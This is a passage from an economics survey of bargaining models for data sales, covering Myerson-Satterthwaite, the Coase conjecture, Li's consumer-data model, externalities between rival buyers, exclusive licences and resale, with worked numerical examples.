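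De Clippel and colleagues also study a game in which both sides propose contracts and then decide whether to insist on their own, at some risk that the talks fail. As this risk shrinks to zero, the efficient equilibrium outcomes approach Myerson's solution under fairly mild conditions, much as the outcome of Rubinstein's game approaches the Nash solution. The result would apply to a data sale in which the private information, such as the number of usable records, becomes known on delivery. It doesn't cover a buyer's private plans for the data, which the seller may never learn.

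### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that the failure of some good deals is a general problem. Their theorem assumes that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, and that each can lie anywhere in an interval. It also assumes that the two intervals overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which a sale takes place exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, unless an outsider subsidises the deal or one side takes part despite expecting to lose.

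In the standard example, the seller's cost and the buyer's value are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale took place, the expected gains would total 1/6. But a seller with a low cost must gain enough from honesty not to claim a higher cost, and a buyer with a high value must gain enough not to claim a lower value. For every worthwhile sale to take place, each side would need an expected gain of 1/6. That is 1/3 in total, so a subsidy of at least 1/6 would have to cover the difference.

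Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a game in which both sides submit sealed offers. They trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, in this version at the midpoint of the two offers. In the standard example, the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the linear equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The expected gains from trade are 9/64, or about 0.141, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better without a subsidy. Sales take place 28% of the time, although they would be worthwhile half of the time. Only about 16% of the possible gains are lost, because the deals that fail are those with the least to gain.

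With all amounts multiplied by 100, a hospital group with a cost of 20 asks for 38.3. If a drug company values the records at 100, it bids 75, and the price is 56.7, halfway between the ask and the bid and close to the Nash price of 60. If the company values them at 40, it bids 35, which is below the ask, so there is no sale and a surplus of 20 is lost.

Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, notes that sealed offers achieve the best possible result only because the costs and values happen to be uniformly distributed. Crawford also replaces equilibrium with a model of limited reasoning. If each side treats the other's offer as random, both bargain too hard, and they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2, which happens 12.5% of the time. If each side instead expects the other to reason in this simple way, both are too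 accommodating, and they trade when the gap is at least 1/6, which happens 35% of the time. The loss among real negotiators could therefore be larger or smaller than the theorem's minimum for equilibrium play.

A marketplace between the two sides may make things worse. In the standard example, Myerson and Satterthwaite found that an intermediary with full control over trade would maximise its profit by allowing a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2.

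The theorem doesn't hold in every setting. If the seller's cost can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's value only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale, because neither the cost nor the value can fall in between. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2015) drop the assumption that both sides value money linearly and find that efficient trade is generally possible if private information doesn't affect the two sides' preferences too strongly.

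### Known and private costs of selling data

The theorem does not always apply to data sales, because a copy costs almost nothing. If both sides know that the hospital group's cost is 0 and that the records have some value to the drug company, they know that a sale is worthwhile. A price equal to the lowest value the records could have to the company would always lead to a sale.

But a data seller with the power to set the price would not choose this one. Suppose the company's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the hospital group can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The group earns the most on average, 25, by asking for 50. It then sells half the time, and a quarter of the possible gains are lost.

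The theorem also applies when selling has a cost that only the seller knows. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Markets*, point out that data gives its user a competitive advantage, which shrinks when a rival obtains the same data. A hospital group may also know better than anyone how easily an outsider could re-identify its patients. Suppose this hidden cost lies anywhere between 0 and 30, and the company's value anywhere between 20 and 100. The ranges overlap, so some worthwhile sales must fail, but the loss can be small. At a fixed price of 30 the hospital group always agrees, and the only sales lost are to companies that value the records at less than 30, which lose about 3% of the possible gains.

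Private costs also weaken the link between the seller's disagreement payoff and the price. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) considers two sides who know that agreement is efficient but don't know each other's disagreement payoffs. If the sides are dividing a sum of money, or if their disagreement payoffs are independent, a procedure that always ends in agreement cannot give a side more for having a better disagreement payoff. Under the price formula, a hospital group with a disagreement payoff of 30 receives 75 instead of 60. But if the drug company cannot check the 30, every hospital group will claim it. The procedure must then either ignore the claim or let some talks fail when a group makes it.

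### Repeated offers and the Coase conjecture

Most data sellers have no mediator. They name a price and may later lower it. Suppose the hospital group's cost is 0, the records are worth either 100 or 40 to the drug company with equal probability, and only the group makes offers. Both sides have a discount factor of 0.9.

If the group can commit to never changing its price, it can ask for 40 and always sell, or ask for 100 and sell half the time. Asking for 100 earns it 50 on average, which is the most it can get.

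Without commitment, the plan fails after the first refusal. If every company with a value of 100 accepts, a refusal means that the value is 40, and the group then does best to ask for 40. A company with a value of 100 expects this. If it waits, it gains 60 a round later, which is worth 54 today, so it will pay at most 46 now. The group therefore opens at 46 and drops to 40 if the company refuses. On average it earns 0.5 × 46 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 40 = 41, slightly more than the 40 it would get by asking for 40 at once.

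A longer series of price cuts would not help. The company would pay 51.4 in the first round if it expected a price of 46 in the second. But the group will ask for 46 only if it still thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the value is 100. That requires most companies with a value of 100 to refuse the opening offer, and the group would then earn only about 38.6.

The group earns 50 − 10d, where d is the discount factor. If each round is a tenth as long, the group opens at a price of 40.6 and earns 40.1. This illustrates the Coase conjecture, which holds that as offers become more frequent, the earnings of a seller that cannot commit to its future prices fall toward the lowest value the buyer might have. If the group knew the company's value, it could charge exactly that value, 100 or 40, and earn 70 on average.

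This result requires the buyer's lowest possible value to be above the seller's cost, because otherwise other equilibria can give the seller much more. It also requires that only the buyer has private information. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, models repeated offers when both sides have private information, and finds that they must communicate some of what they know before they can agree. This helps explain the delays that Rubinstein's game rules out. Falling prices also have a practical use. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found that the language models that bargained best used sequences of offers to charge different buyers different prices.

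### Li's model of selling consumer data

In the example above, the hospital group could change the price but not the data. Data sellers can also remove records from a file at no cost. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li, 2026) examines how this option affects the Coase conjecture.

The data seller is a broker that sells datasets made up of consumer profiles. The data buyer is a producer that needs a consumer's profile to reach that consumer, and the profile lets it charge the most the consumer would pay. Only the buyer knows its production cost. A profile is worth the most the consumer would pay minus this cost. If the cost is higher, the profile is worth nothing and the buyer throws it away. A buyer with a lower cost therefore values any dataset more. Every dataset must include the consumers whom even the highest-cost buyer could serve at a profit. The seller makes an offer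 in each round, and the game ends when the buyer accepts. Both sides lose time after a refusal. Li looks for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is similar to a subgame perfect equilibrium but also requires the seller to revise its beliefs sensibly after a refusal.

If the seller could commit, it would offer different datasets at different prices. A buyer with cost c would receive the consumers who would pay at least

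c + G(c)/g(c)

where G(c) is the share of buyers with a cost below c and g(c) is the density of buyers at c. The threshold never goes above the highest possible cost. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 3, the threshold is 2c, so a buyer with a cost of 1 doesn't get the consumers who would pay between 1 and 2, although it could profit from them. Leaving them out makes this dataset less attractive to buyers with lower costs, and the seller can charge those buyers more for a larger one.

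In a simplified version with two possible costs, the seller has profiles of 20 consumers who would pay 100 and 10 who would pay 30. The buyer's cost per consumer served is 0 or 40, with equal chance. The full file is worth 2,300 to the low-cost buyer and 1,200 to the high-cost buyer. A short file with only the 20 best consumers is worth 2,000 to the low-cost buyer and 1,200 to the high-cost buyer. If the seller could offer only one file at one price, it would charge 1,200 and always sell, because a price of 2,300 would earn only 1,150 on average. It can do better by offering the short file for 1,200 and the full file for 1,500. The high-cost buyer then takes the short file. The low-cost buyer gains 800 from either file and takes the full one, so the seller expects to earn 1,350.

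Li finds that when the seller can offer a full menu in every round, its inability to commit doesn't matter. In every equilibrium, and for any discount factor, the seller offers the best menu in the first round and every buyer accepts something from it. The menu already sorts the buyers, so the seller has nothing to gain from delay. This part of the result also holds for other goods that a seller can offer in several qualities.

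The result changes if the seller can offer only one file at one price in each round. The most the low-cost buyer will pay for the full file depends on the offer it expects after refusing. If it expects the short file for 1,200, waiting is worth 0.9 × 800 = 720, so it will pay up to 1,580 now. If it expects the full file for 1,200, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1,100 = 990, so it will pay at most 1,310. An opening price of 1,310 would bring the seller only 1,195 on average, so the seller does better to offer the full file for 1,200 in the first round.

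| What the seller can offer | What the buyer expects after a refusal | First offer | Seller's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A menu | Irrelevant, because every buyer accepts | Short file for 1,200 or full file for 1,500 | 1,350 |
| One file at a time | Short file for 1,200 | Full file for 1,580 | 1,330 |
| One file at a time | Full file for 1,200 | Full file for 1,200 | 1,200 |

Either expectation can be correct. Once only the high-cost buyer remains, it will pay 1,200 for either the short file or the full one, because it throws the ten extra profiles away. Supplying the extra profiles costs the seller nothing, so the seller has no reason to prefer one file to the other. Li attributes the multiple equilibria to free disposal by the buyer and zero marginal cost for the seller, which together make several datasets equally efficient for the same buyer.

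Li's general result is a folk theorem, meaning that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes. For any discount factor, there is an equilibrium in which the seller immediately sells all its profiles at the price the highest-cost buyer would pay. If both sides are patient enough, the seller can earn any amount between its profit in that equilibrium and just under what it could earn with commitment. In the seller's best equilibria, it offers progressively smaller datasets, each aimed at buyers with higher costs. If it departs from this sequence, buyers expect it to keep the dataset unchanged from then on and cut the price to the minimum. This expectation, which Li interprets as a kind of reputation, keeps the seller from departing.

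Even the highest-cost buyer values the data, so the standard Coase argument would predict a single low price. Li compares the result with a model by Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere in which the lowest-value buyer gets nothing from the good. In their model, nobody loses if the sale to that buyer comes late, which allows many equilibria. In Li's model, the timing matters but the choice of dataset doesn't.

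To check that the result depends on the special costs of data, Li solves a similar game for a good that costs more to supply at higher quality. There are two types of buyer, and quality x costs the seller x²/2, so each type has exactly one efficient quality. After the buyers who care most about quality have bought, the seller strictly prefers to lower the quality for the rest, and everyone can predict this. The equilibrium outcome is essentially unique, and delay disappears as the two sides become patient. The same would happen in the two-cost example if the ten extra profiles cost the seller even a little to supply. The seller would drop them as soon as only the high-cost buyer remained, and the equilibrium in which it earns 1,200 would disappear.

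### Can the models predict one price?

If Li is right, an analyst could know the value of the data, the costs, the fallbacks and the patience of both sides, and still be unable to predict the price. In the two-cost example, the same low-cost buyer pays 1,200 or 1,580 for the same file, depending on what it expects the seller to do after a refusal. Fitting the Nash formula to the two prices would give two different bargaining weights, although neither side had become more patient or skilful. Li suggests that a seller's reputation, past dealings between the two sides or the customs of a marketplace could settle which price they reach.

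But the range of prices may be narrow. If the most that consumers would pay is spread evenly between 0 and 10, and buyers' costs between 0 and 3, the seller's lowest equilibrium earnings are about 3% below what it could earn with commitment. In the two-cost example the gap is 11%. Li assumes that the seller would not want to exclude high-cost buyers when selling a single file, and doesn't work out the full range of outcomes without this assumption. The model has one seller and one sale, with no renewals, competitors or resale.

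The uncertainty should be smallest for sellers that list several versions of a dataset side by side, since they come close to offering a menu, and larger for sellers that make private proposals one at a time. AWS Data Exchange, for instance, lets sellers make private offers on terms that differ from their public ones, but outsiders generally cannot see whether the buyer received several alternatives or just one. Li doesn't treat price differences between real datasets as evidence for the model, because they could also come from differences in quality, reliability or legal compliance. A direct test would need records of what sellers offered after each refusal, which existing marketplace data generally lack.

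## Models in which a data sale changes the parties' other profits

In the models so far, selling the records costs the hospital group 20 and does not change its other income. Real sales often do change that income. The hospital group still has the records afterwards, but the drug company may use them to compete with it, may send useful patient data back, or may insist that nobody else gets a copy. Economists call an effect on someone's profit, other than through the price, an externality.

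### How other profits enter the price formula

Let e be the change that the sale makes to the data seller's other profits, positive if they rise and negative if they fall. The seller's net cost is then c − e instead of c, and the price formula becomes

P = c − e + dS + w(V − c + e − dS − dB)

With equal strength and no fallbacks this is (V + c − e)/2. The table keeps V = 100 and c = 20.

| Effect of the sale on the hospital group | e | Surplus | Price |
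|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | 60 |
| Strengthens a competitor | −30 | 50 | 75 |
| Strengthens a competitor a great deal | −90 | −10 | No deal |
| Brings back useful patient data | 50 | 130 | 35 |
| Brings back very valuable patient data | 150 | 230 | −15 |

A negative price means that the hospital group pays the drug company to take the records. With equal bargaining weights, this happens when the group's side benefit e exceeds V + c, which is 120 here. The threshold is lower if the seller has less bargaining power. If the group's weight is 0.25, the price is negative when e exceeds about 53.

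When the buyer and seller compete, part of the buyer's gain also comes at the seller's expense. Suppose the hospital group sells diagnostic software, and 60 of the 100 that the drug company would earn from the records comes from customers it takes from the group. The sale then creates a surplus of only 20, and the price is 90. A sale between direct rivals needs gains from other sources, such as lower costs, new products or customers taken from third firms.

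The hospital group's loss to competition counts in full, unlike an outside option, because the group still earns its pre-sale profit during the talks.

### A price interval for rival traders

*A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* (Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo, 2025) calculates V and e from a model of competition. Several players each pay a fee of 1 and bet on heads or tails, much as traders bet on whether an asset will rise or fall. Those who guess right share the pot, and if nobody does, everyone gets the fee back. All players see the same public record of past outcomes. The data seller also has a longer private record and can sell part of it to one other player, the data buyer. The remaining players don't know that anyone has extra data. Each player estimates the chance of heads as (heads seen + 1) / (outcomes seen + 2).

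The lower bound on the price is the seller's expected winnings without the sale minus its expected winnings with it. The upper bound is the buyer's expected winnings with the data minus its expected winnings without it. A sale at a price of zero or more is possible if the upper bound is positive and at least as high as the lower bound.

Suppose there are five players and the public record is balanced, so that uninformed players bet at random. If the buyer had the piece for sale, it would put the chance of heads at 0.25 and bet on tails. The seller, using its full record, puts the chance at 0.4 and also bets on tails. Without a sale, the seller expects to win 0.19. With a sale, it has to share the pot with the buyer whenever tails comes up, and it expects to lose 0.03. The lower bound on the price is therefore 0.22. The data reduces the buyer's expected loss only from 0.05 to 0.03, so the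 upper bound is about 0.02 and no price works. If the sale went ahead anyway, the three uninformed players would gain at the expense of the two informed ones, which the study calls the "blessing of ignorance".

The next table gives solutions to the same game for other values of the seller's estimate. Casaburi and colleagues don't pick a price inside the interval, so the last column adds the Nash price for equal bargaining strength, which is the midpoint.

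| Seller's estimate of the chance of heads | Lower bound | Upper bound | Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.02 | No deal |
| 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.70 | −0.27 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| 0.90 | −0.36 | −0.58 | No deal |

At 0.50 both sides gain even without a payment. The buyer bets on tails and the seller responds by betting on heads, so they never share a pot, and their gains come at the other players' expense. At 0.70 the data misleads the buyer, and the seller would gain enough from the buyer's mistake to compensate the buyer. At 0.90 the buyer loses more than the seller gains, so no payment can leave both better off.

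Whether a sale is possible also depends on the number of competitors. With a seller's estimate of 0.4, Casaburi and colleagues find that a sale requires at least 12 players. With 12 players, the bounds are almost equal, at 0.1085 and 0.1095. One more informed rival does the seller little harm when there are many uninformed players to win money from.

When the players dislike uncertainty about their own estimates, the price depends on the length of the record as well as on the estimate it leads to. A longer record raises the lower bound if it moves the buyer towards the seller's estimate, and lowers it if it moves the buyer away.

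The model is weak as a theory of negotiation because the seller's estimate determines both bounds. The upper bound is what the seller thinks the data is worth to the buyer, which the buyer cannot calculate without seeing the data. The negative prices are also hard to interpret as predictions, because a buyer that trusted the misleading record would want to pay for it, and a buyer offered money to take it would probably become suspicious. One extension suggested in the study is a buyer that considers why the seller chose a particular piece of the record.

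### Competitors that pay each other in data

*Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) applies the Nash bargaining solution to two firms that swap data, so each is both a seller and a buyer. In the paper's running example, taxi companies train machine learning models on trip data to lower their costs. Each extra record lowers a firm's costs by less than the one before. Sharing data lowers both firms' costs, but each then faces a more efficient rival.

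They begin with an all-or-nothing swap. A firm agrees only if its competitor holds a large enough fraction of their combined data. When the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the condition for firm i to gain from the swap is

(2 − γ)(nᵢ^−β − (n₁ + n₂)^−β) > γ(nⱼ^−β − nᵢ^−β)

where nᵢ and nⱼ are the sizes of the two datasets, γ measures how similar the firms' products are, with a maximum of 1, and β is higher for easier learning tasks. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, the competitor must hold at least 39% of the combined data. With γ = 0.4, 31% is enough. If the firms compete on price, which is a harsher form of competition, the threshold at γ = 0.8 rises to 43%. It falls when the task is harder, because extra data is then worth more. If the products don't compete at all, both firms always gain.

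The firms can also share any fraction of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov choose the two fractions that maximise the Nash product, with the firms' profits without sharing as the disagreement point. The smaller firm always shares everything. The larger firm shares only enough to reach the bargaining solution, which can be very little. If it has twice as much data as the smaller firm and β = 1, it shares about 16% of its records at γ = 0.8 and about 38% at γ = 0.4. If it has ten times as much, it shares about 0.1% at γ = 0.8. These approximations hold when data changes costs only slightly compared with the firms' margins.

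The firms in this model can't pay each other money, which lowers their joint profit. Under the same approximation, joint profit rises with every record either firm shares, so the best deal is to share everything and divide the gain with a cash payment. Under the Nash solution with cash, the smaller firm in the ten-to-one case pays the larger one about 70% of its own gain from the swap.

With three or four firms, the outcome depends on the order in which they negotiate. Tsoy and Konstantinov let the firm with the most data propose groups first and simulated 10,000 sets of firms for each setting. The average group was smaller when the products were more similar and when the learning task was easier.

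Data that lowers costs is a favourable case for sharing. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Selling Data to a Competitor*, note that firms tend to compete harder when they know more about consumers, which lowers prices and profits. A sale of consumer data can therefore shrink the total profit the seller and buyer have to divide. They also find that requiring consumers' opt-in consent can lead to sales that leave nobody worse off.

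### When the data seller pays

A seller may pay a buyer to take its data because of what the buyer would do without it. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) studies a content firm, such as a publisher, and a generative AI platform that competes with it for users. The model has no Nash bargaining. The price per unit of data is set outside the model, the firm chooses what fraction of its content to share, and the platform must take everything the firm shares. The platform then decides how much similar material to buy from outside experts.

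In their example, the users are worth 1 in total to whichever side serves them, and a complete set of expert material costs the platform 0.32. If the firm shares nothing, the platform buys the complete set and attracts every user. The firm earns 0 and the platform 0.68. If the firm shares 68% of its content, the platform gains nothing by adding expert material, so it buys none, and the firm keeps 32% of the users. At a price of −0.1 per unit, the firm pays the platform 0.068 and ends up with 0.252, while the platform ends up with 0.748. Both earn more than they would without sharing.

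If the two sides in the same example negotiated a fee for this 68%, the Nash solution would predict a price of −0.16, or about −0.24 per unit. The content adds nothing to the platform's profit, because the 0.32 it saves on experts exactly offsets the 0.32 it loses by leaving some users with the firm. The firm's profit rises by 0.32, so the price formula has V = 0, c = 0 and e = 0.32. The surplus of 0.32 is the cost of the expert material that the platform no longer buys.

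Taitler and colleagues show that in their basic model every price that benefits both sides is zero or negative. This result depends on how well expert material replaces the firm's content. In an extension where the two sources overlap less, positive prices can also benefit both sides. The result also seems to depend on the platform being able to obtain a substitute. Without one, the platform would have a lower disagreement payoff, and the firm would have no reason to fear its refusal to buy.

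*The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets*, by Bhargava, Dubus and colleagues, gives another reason for a seller to accept a price of zero. A large technology firm enters the market of a smaller specialist, whose data would improve the large firm's main product. Once the large firm receives data from the specialist's customers, it benefits when the specialist sells more. It therefore invests and produces less in the specialist's market, and the specialist expands. If both firms' spending on quality were fixed, sharing would hurt the specialist by making its rival stronger.

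In the price formula, V and e are both positive. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that either firm could pay the other, depending on bargaining power, up to the amount the paying firm gains. If the large firm stayed out of the specialist's market, sharing would not affect the specialist's profit, so the specialist would accept any positive payment. Entering the market therefore gets the large firm better terms for the data. Consumers in that market lose because competition there is weaker.

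### Bargaining over a share of revenue

Many data deals have no fixed price and instead give the seller a share of what the buyer earns. Li and Wang (2018), in *Pricing Mechanism in Information Goods*, show that the choice of terms to negotiate then affects the size of the surplus. A data seller supplies an application maker, for example with a digital map for a navigation app. The application maker charges users a retail price p, and each user also generates data worth d to the seller. The potential value of the application is v, and r measures how certain that value is, with r = 0 as the most uncertain case. The share of potential users who buy is

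D = 1 − 2p / ((1 + r)v)

If the seller receives a fraction α of the retail price, it earns (αp + d)D and the application maker earns (1 − α)pD. Both sides earn nothing without a deal, and they have equal bargaining power.

If v = 12, d = 1 and r = 0, then D = 1 − p/6. Suppose the two sides bargain only over α, and the application maker then sets the retail price. The application maker maximises pD whatever the share, so it charges 3 and half of the potential users buy. The Nash product is then largest at α = 1/3, where each side earns 1.

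The total surplus would be larger at a lower retail price. Each user brings in p for the two sides to divide and d = 1 for the seller, so together they would maximise (p + 1)(1 − p/6) by setting p = 2.5. The application maker has no reason to charge 2.5, because the seller gets the data that extra users generate. If the sides bargain over α and p together, they agree on p = 2.5 and α = 0.3.

| Arrangement | Seller's share | Retail price | Users who buy | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
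|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller sets a fee of 2.5 per use | None | 4.25 | 29% | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Bargaining over the share | 1/3 | 3 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Bargaining over the share and the retail price | 0.3 | 2.5 | 58% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Bargaining over the share alone wastes about 0.04, or 2% of the possible surplus. The waste equals d²/(2(1 + r)v), so it is zero when d = 0 and quadruples when the value of user data doubles. The waste is much larger in the fee arrangement because each side adds its own margin to the price. The seller earns the same from setting a fee as from bargaining over everything, so a seller that can set the fee has no reason to give up that power.

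A contract can also lead the application maker to choose the retail price that maximizes joint profit, without setting the price itself. Li and Wang combine a revenue share ρ for the seller with a fee per use of (ρ − 1)d. The fee is negative, so the seller pays the application maker for each use. With ρ = 0.5, the seller pays 0.5 per use. The application maker then earns half of the joint profit, so it chooses p = 2.5. Other values of ρ divide the same maximum surplus in other proportions.

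Their claim that a seller has no incentive to hide the value of its user data looks doubtful. They calculate that hiding it would raise the seller's share of revenue to one half but lower its profit. This calculation leaves out the user data that a dishonest seller would still collect. In the example, such a seller would earn 0.75 from its share of revenue and 0.5 from user data, or 1.25 in total, while an honest seller earns 1. A buyer therefore has to estimate d for itself.

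### Exclusive licences and Nash-in-Nash

When a data seller can sell to competing buyers, each buyer's gain depends on who else has the data. Zhang and colleagues note that a buyer can benefit from another buyer having the data if the two work together. For competitors, *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (Hossain and Chen, 2023) distinguishes two forms of harm. An independent externality hurts a firm when its rival gets the data, whether or not the firm has it too. A joint externality arises only when both firms have the data, for example because they target the same customers.

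Economists often use a method called Nash-in-Nash to price several licences at once. The seller bargains with each buyer separately, and each price is the Nash bargaining solution for that pair, assuming all the other deals go ahead on their expected terms. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium made up of Nash bargains, in which no pair wants to change its deal given the others.

Suppose a hospital group can license its records to two competing drug companies. Each licence costs the group 20, and all parties have equal bargaining power, so each price is halfway between that cost and the company's gain from buying. A company gains 100 if it alone has the records, and a rival's licence does harm of 50. If the harm is joint, it occurs only when both companies have licences. A company then gains only 50 from a licence when its rival has one, so each pays 35. If the harm is independent, a company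 loses 50 when its rival buys, whether or not it buys too. It still gains 100 from its own licence, so each pays 60.

| Harm from the rival's licence | Sale | Price per licence | Hospital group's gain | Total gain of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Two licences | 35 | 30 | 60 |
| Joint | Exclusive, talks with one company | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Joint | Exclusive, companies bid against each other | 100 | 80 | 80 |
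| Independent | Two licences | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Independent | Exclusive, talks with one company | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Independent | Exclusive, companies bid against each other | 150 | 130 | 30 |

With independent harm and two licences, each company ends up 10 worse off than if neither had bought the records. Neither can do better by refusing alone, because it would then lose 50. If the companies bid for an exclusive licence, each will pay up to 150 to get the records rather than let its rival have them, as in the model by Bounie and colleagues. The hospital group then prefers an exclusive sale, even though it halves the total gain.

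*Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a seller that sets the terms of sale instead of bargaining. As competition between the two buyers intensifies, the seller's revenue rises and total welfare falls. The seller earns more because it can threaten each buyer with an exclusive deal for the other.

A weakness of Nash-in-Nash is its assumption that if talks with one company fail, the other still pays the price it had expected to pay as one of two licensees. In the joint case, the remaining company would become the only holder of the records and would pay 60 in new talks instead of 35. If everyone expects this and treats it as the hospital group's disagreement payoff, the price of each of the two licences rises to about 43. The group then gains about 47 from two licences, more than the 40 it gets from exclusive talks with one company, so it now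 prefers two licences. An analyst who uses the method should therefore ask whether the contracts could be renegotiated.

An exclusive licence is also worth its price only if the seller keeps it exclusive. The next section covers later sales to the buyer's rivals and resale by the buyer.

### Talks with a consultant

Many data buyers need outside help to use the data. *Bargaining over Data and Analytics* examines how a buyer should organise its talks with a data seller and a consultant. Three-way talks let the buyer capture more of the value the consultant adds, but they can also give the consultant part of the value of the data.

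A simplified example shows how both can happen. Suppose the data and the consultant's analysis are together worth 100 to the buyer, the analysis is useless without the data, and nobody has costs. In separate talks, the consultant and the buyer split what the analysis adds, and the seller and the buyer then split the rest. In three-way talks, any party can block the deal, so the Nash bargaining solution gives each a third.

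| Value of the data alone | Value added by the analysis | Talks | Seller | Buyer | Consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | Separate | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | Three-way | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 90 | Separate | 27.5 | 27.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 90 | Three-way | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

In this example, the buyer does better in three-way talks when the analysis adds more than two thirds of the total value, and worse when it adds less.

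The seller may also be able to analyse the data itself. *Bargaining over Data and Analytics* finds that a bundle of data and analysis can be the seller's best choice even if the consultant's analysis is better, and that selling data alone can be best even if the seller has its own analysts. In the example where the data alone is worth 60, the seller gets 40 by selling the data and leaving the analysis to the consultant. If the seller's own analysis would add 30, a bundle is worth 90 to a buyer that does not hire the consultant, and the seller gets 45. The bundle is worth 10 less than the data with the consultant's analysis, but the consultant no longer takes 20. If the seller's analysis would add only 10, the seller would get 35 from the bundle, so it does better to sell the data alone.

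The seller's bargaining weight doesn't affect that comparison, because it multiplies the seller's gain from both kinds of sale. It does matter in the study's own framework, where weak sellers tend to prefer bundles and non-exclusive licences. The drug companies' bidding contest gives the opposite result for licences. The exclusive price there doesn't depend on the hospital group's weight, so a weak group has the most to gain from exclusivity, and two licences are better for the group only if its weight is above about 0.81. Whether a weak seller should grant an exclusive licence therefore seems to depend on whether it can get the buyers to bid against each other.

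## Models in which the buyer can resell the data

After the hospital group sells its records, the drug company holds a perfect copy that it could sell to others. The next buyer could then buy from either of them, so the price in one negotiation depends on who else might trade.

### Properties that make resale possible

Muto (1986), in *An Information Good Market with Symmetric Externalities*, studied how far information spreads from a single owner through trade. Polanski, in *Communication networks, externalities and the price of information* (2019), credits Muto with four properties that distinguish information from other goods:

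- Free replication: anyone who has the good can make perfect copies at almost no cost.
- Indivisibility: an owner benefits from one copy and gains nothing from another.
- Irreversibility: a buyer cannot return the good or cancel the sale.
- Negative external effects: each owner's benefit falls when another trader gets a copy.

Resale threatens the seller because copying is free, so the buyer can sell copies while keeping its own, and the seller cannot take the data back. Negative external effects can deter resale, since a company that profits from data its rivals lack has a reason not to supply them. But this protects the price only if every other holder also refuses to sell. If the hospital group is going to supply the rival anyway, the drug company no longer has this reason to refuse.

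### One seller and two buyers

In *Reselling information*, Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2024) study how much a seller can earn when it cannot prevent resale, leaving out harm between buyers. In their main example, applied here to the hospital group, the records are worth 1 each to companies A and B, and copies cost nothing. Each pair of parties meets at random times, on average m times a year, and everyone discounts the future at rate r.

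When two parties meet, they may trade at the Nash price with equal bargaining weights. Their disagreement points are endogenous, because each side's disagreement payoff is what it expects from the rest of the game if this meeting ends without a deal.

If the companies cannot resell, the group has two separate negotiations and the price is 1/2 in each. Now suppose that resale is possible and A already has the records. B can buy them from the group or from A. Let g be the value today of receiving 1 at B's next meeting with a seller, if that seller turns out to be the group:

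g = m / (r + 2m)

If the group and B fail to agree on a price p, the group makes the sale only if it meets B again before A does, so its disagreement payoff is gp. B can buy from whichever seller it meets next, so its disagreement payoff is 2g(1 − p). The price formula, with V = 1, c = 0 and w = 0.5, then gives

p = gp + 0.5(1 − gp − 2g(1 − p))

which simplifies to

p = r / (2r + m)

The price is about 0.083 if m/r is 10 and about 0.0098 if m/r is 100. With a discount rate of 10% a year, a ratio of 100 means ten meetings a year. B never meets both sellers at once, so they never bid against each other directly, but the price falls almost to zero. After a failed meeting, B has only a short wait, while the group has an even chance of losing the sale to A.

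### Why the first buyer also refuses to pay

The low resale price affects the group's first sale too. Suppose that nobody has bought yet, and that everyone expects each meeting between the group and a company to end in a sale. If A refuses a price of p and meetings are frequent, there is about an even chance that the group meets A again first, which puts A back where it started. Otherwise B buys first, and A can then get the records for almost nothing. A's gain from buying now is therefore about

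(1 − p) − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.5 = −p/2

This is negative at any positive price, so each company prefers to let the other buy first, and the price of the first sale also falls towards zero. When meetings are less frequent, A pays a positive price to avoid waiting. The full equations give a first price of 0.22 when m/r is 10 and 0.03 when m/r is 100.

### Refusing to sell to anyone but one buyer

The group can avoid this outcome by refusing to sell to B until A has bought. A can then no longer buy second, so it bargains with the group as if nobody else existed, and the price returns to 1/2.

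The refusal has to be credible when the group meets B. If they traded at once, their joint gain would be about 1, the value of the records to B, because the group could then charge A almost nothing. If they wait, B expects to get the records almost free after A has bought them, and the group expects 1/2 from A. Their expected joint gain is then about 1.5, so neither has a reason to break the arrangement. Meetings must be frequent for this to hold. In the example, the refusal stops being credible when m/r falls below about 5, because the delay then reduces the joint gain too much.

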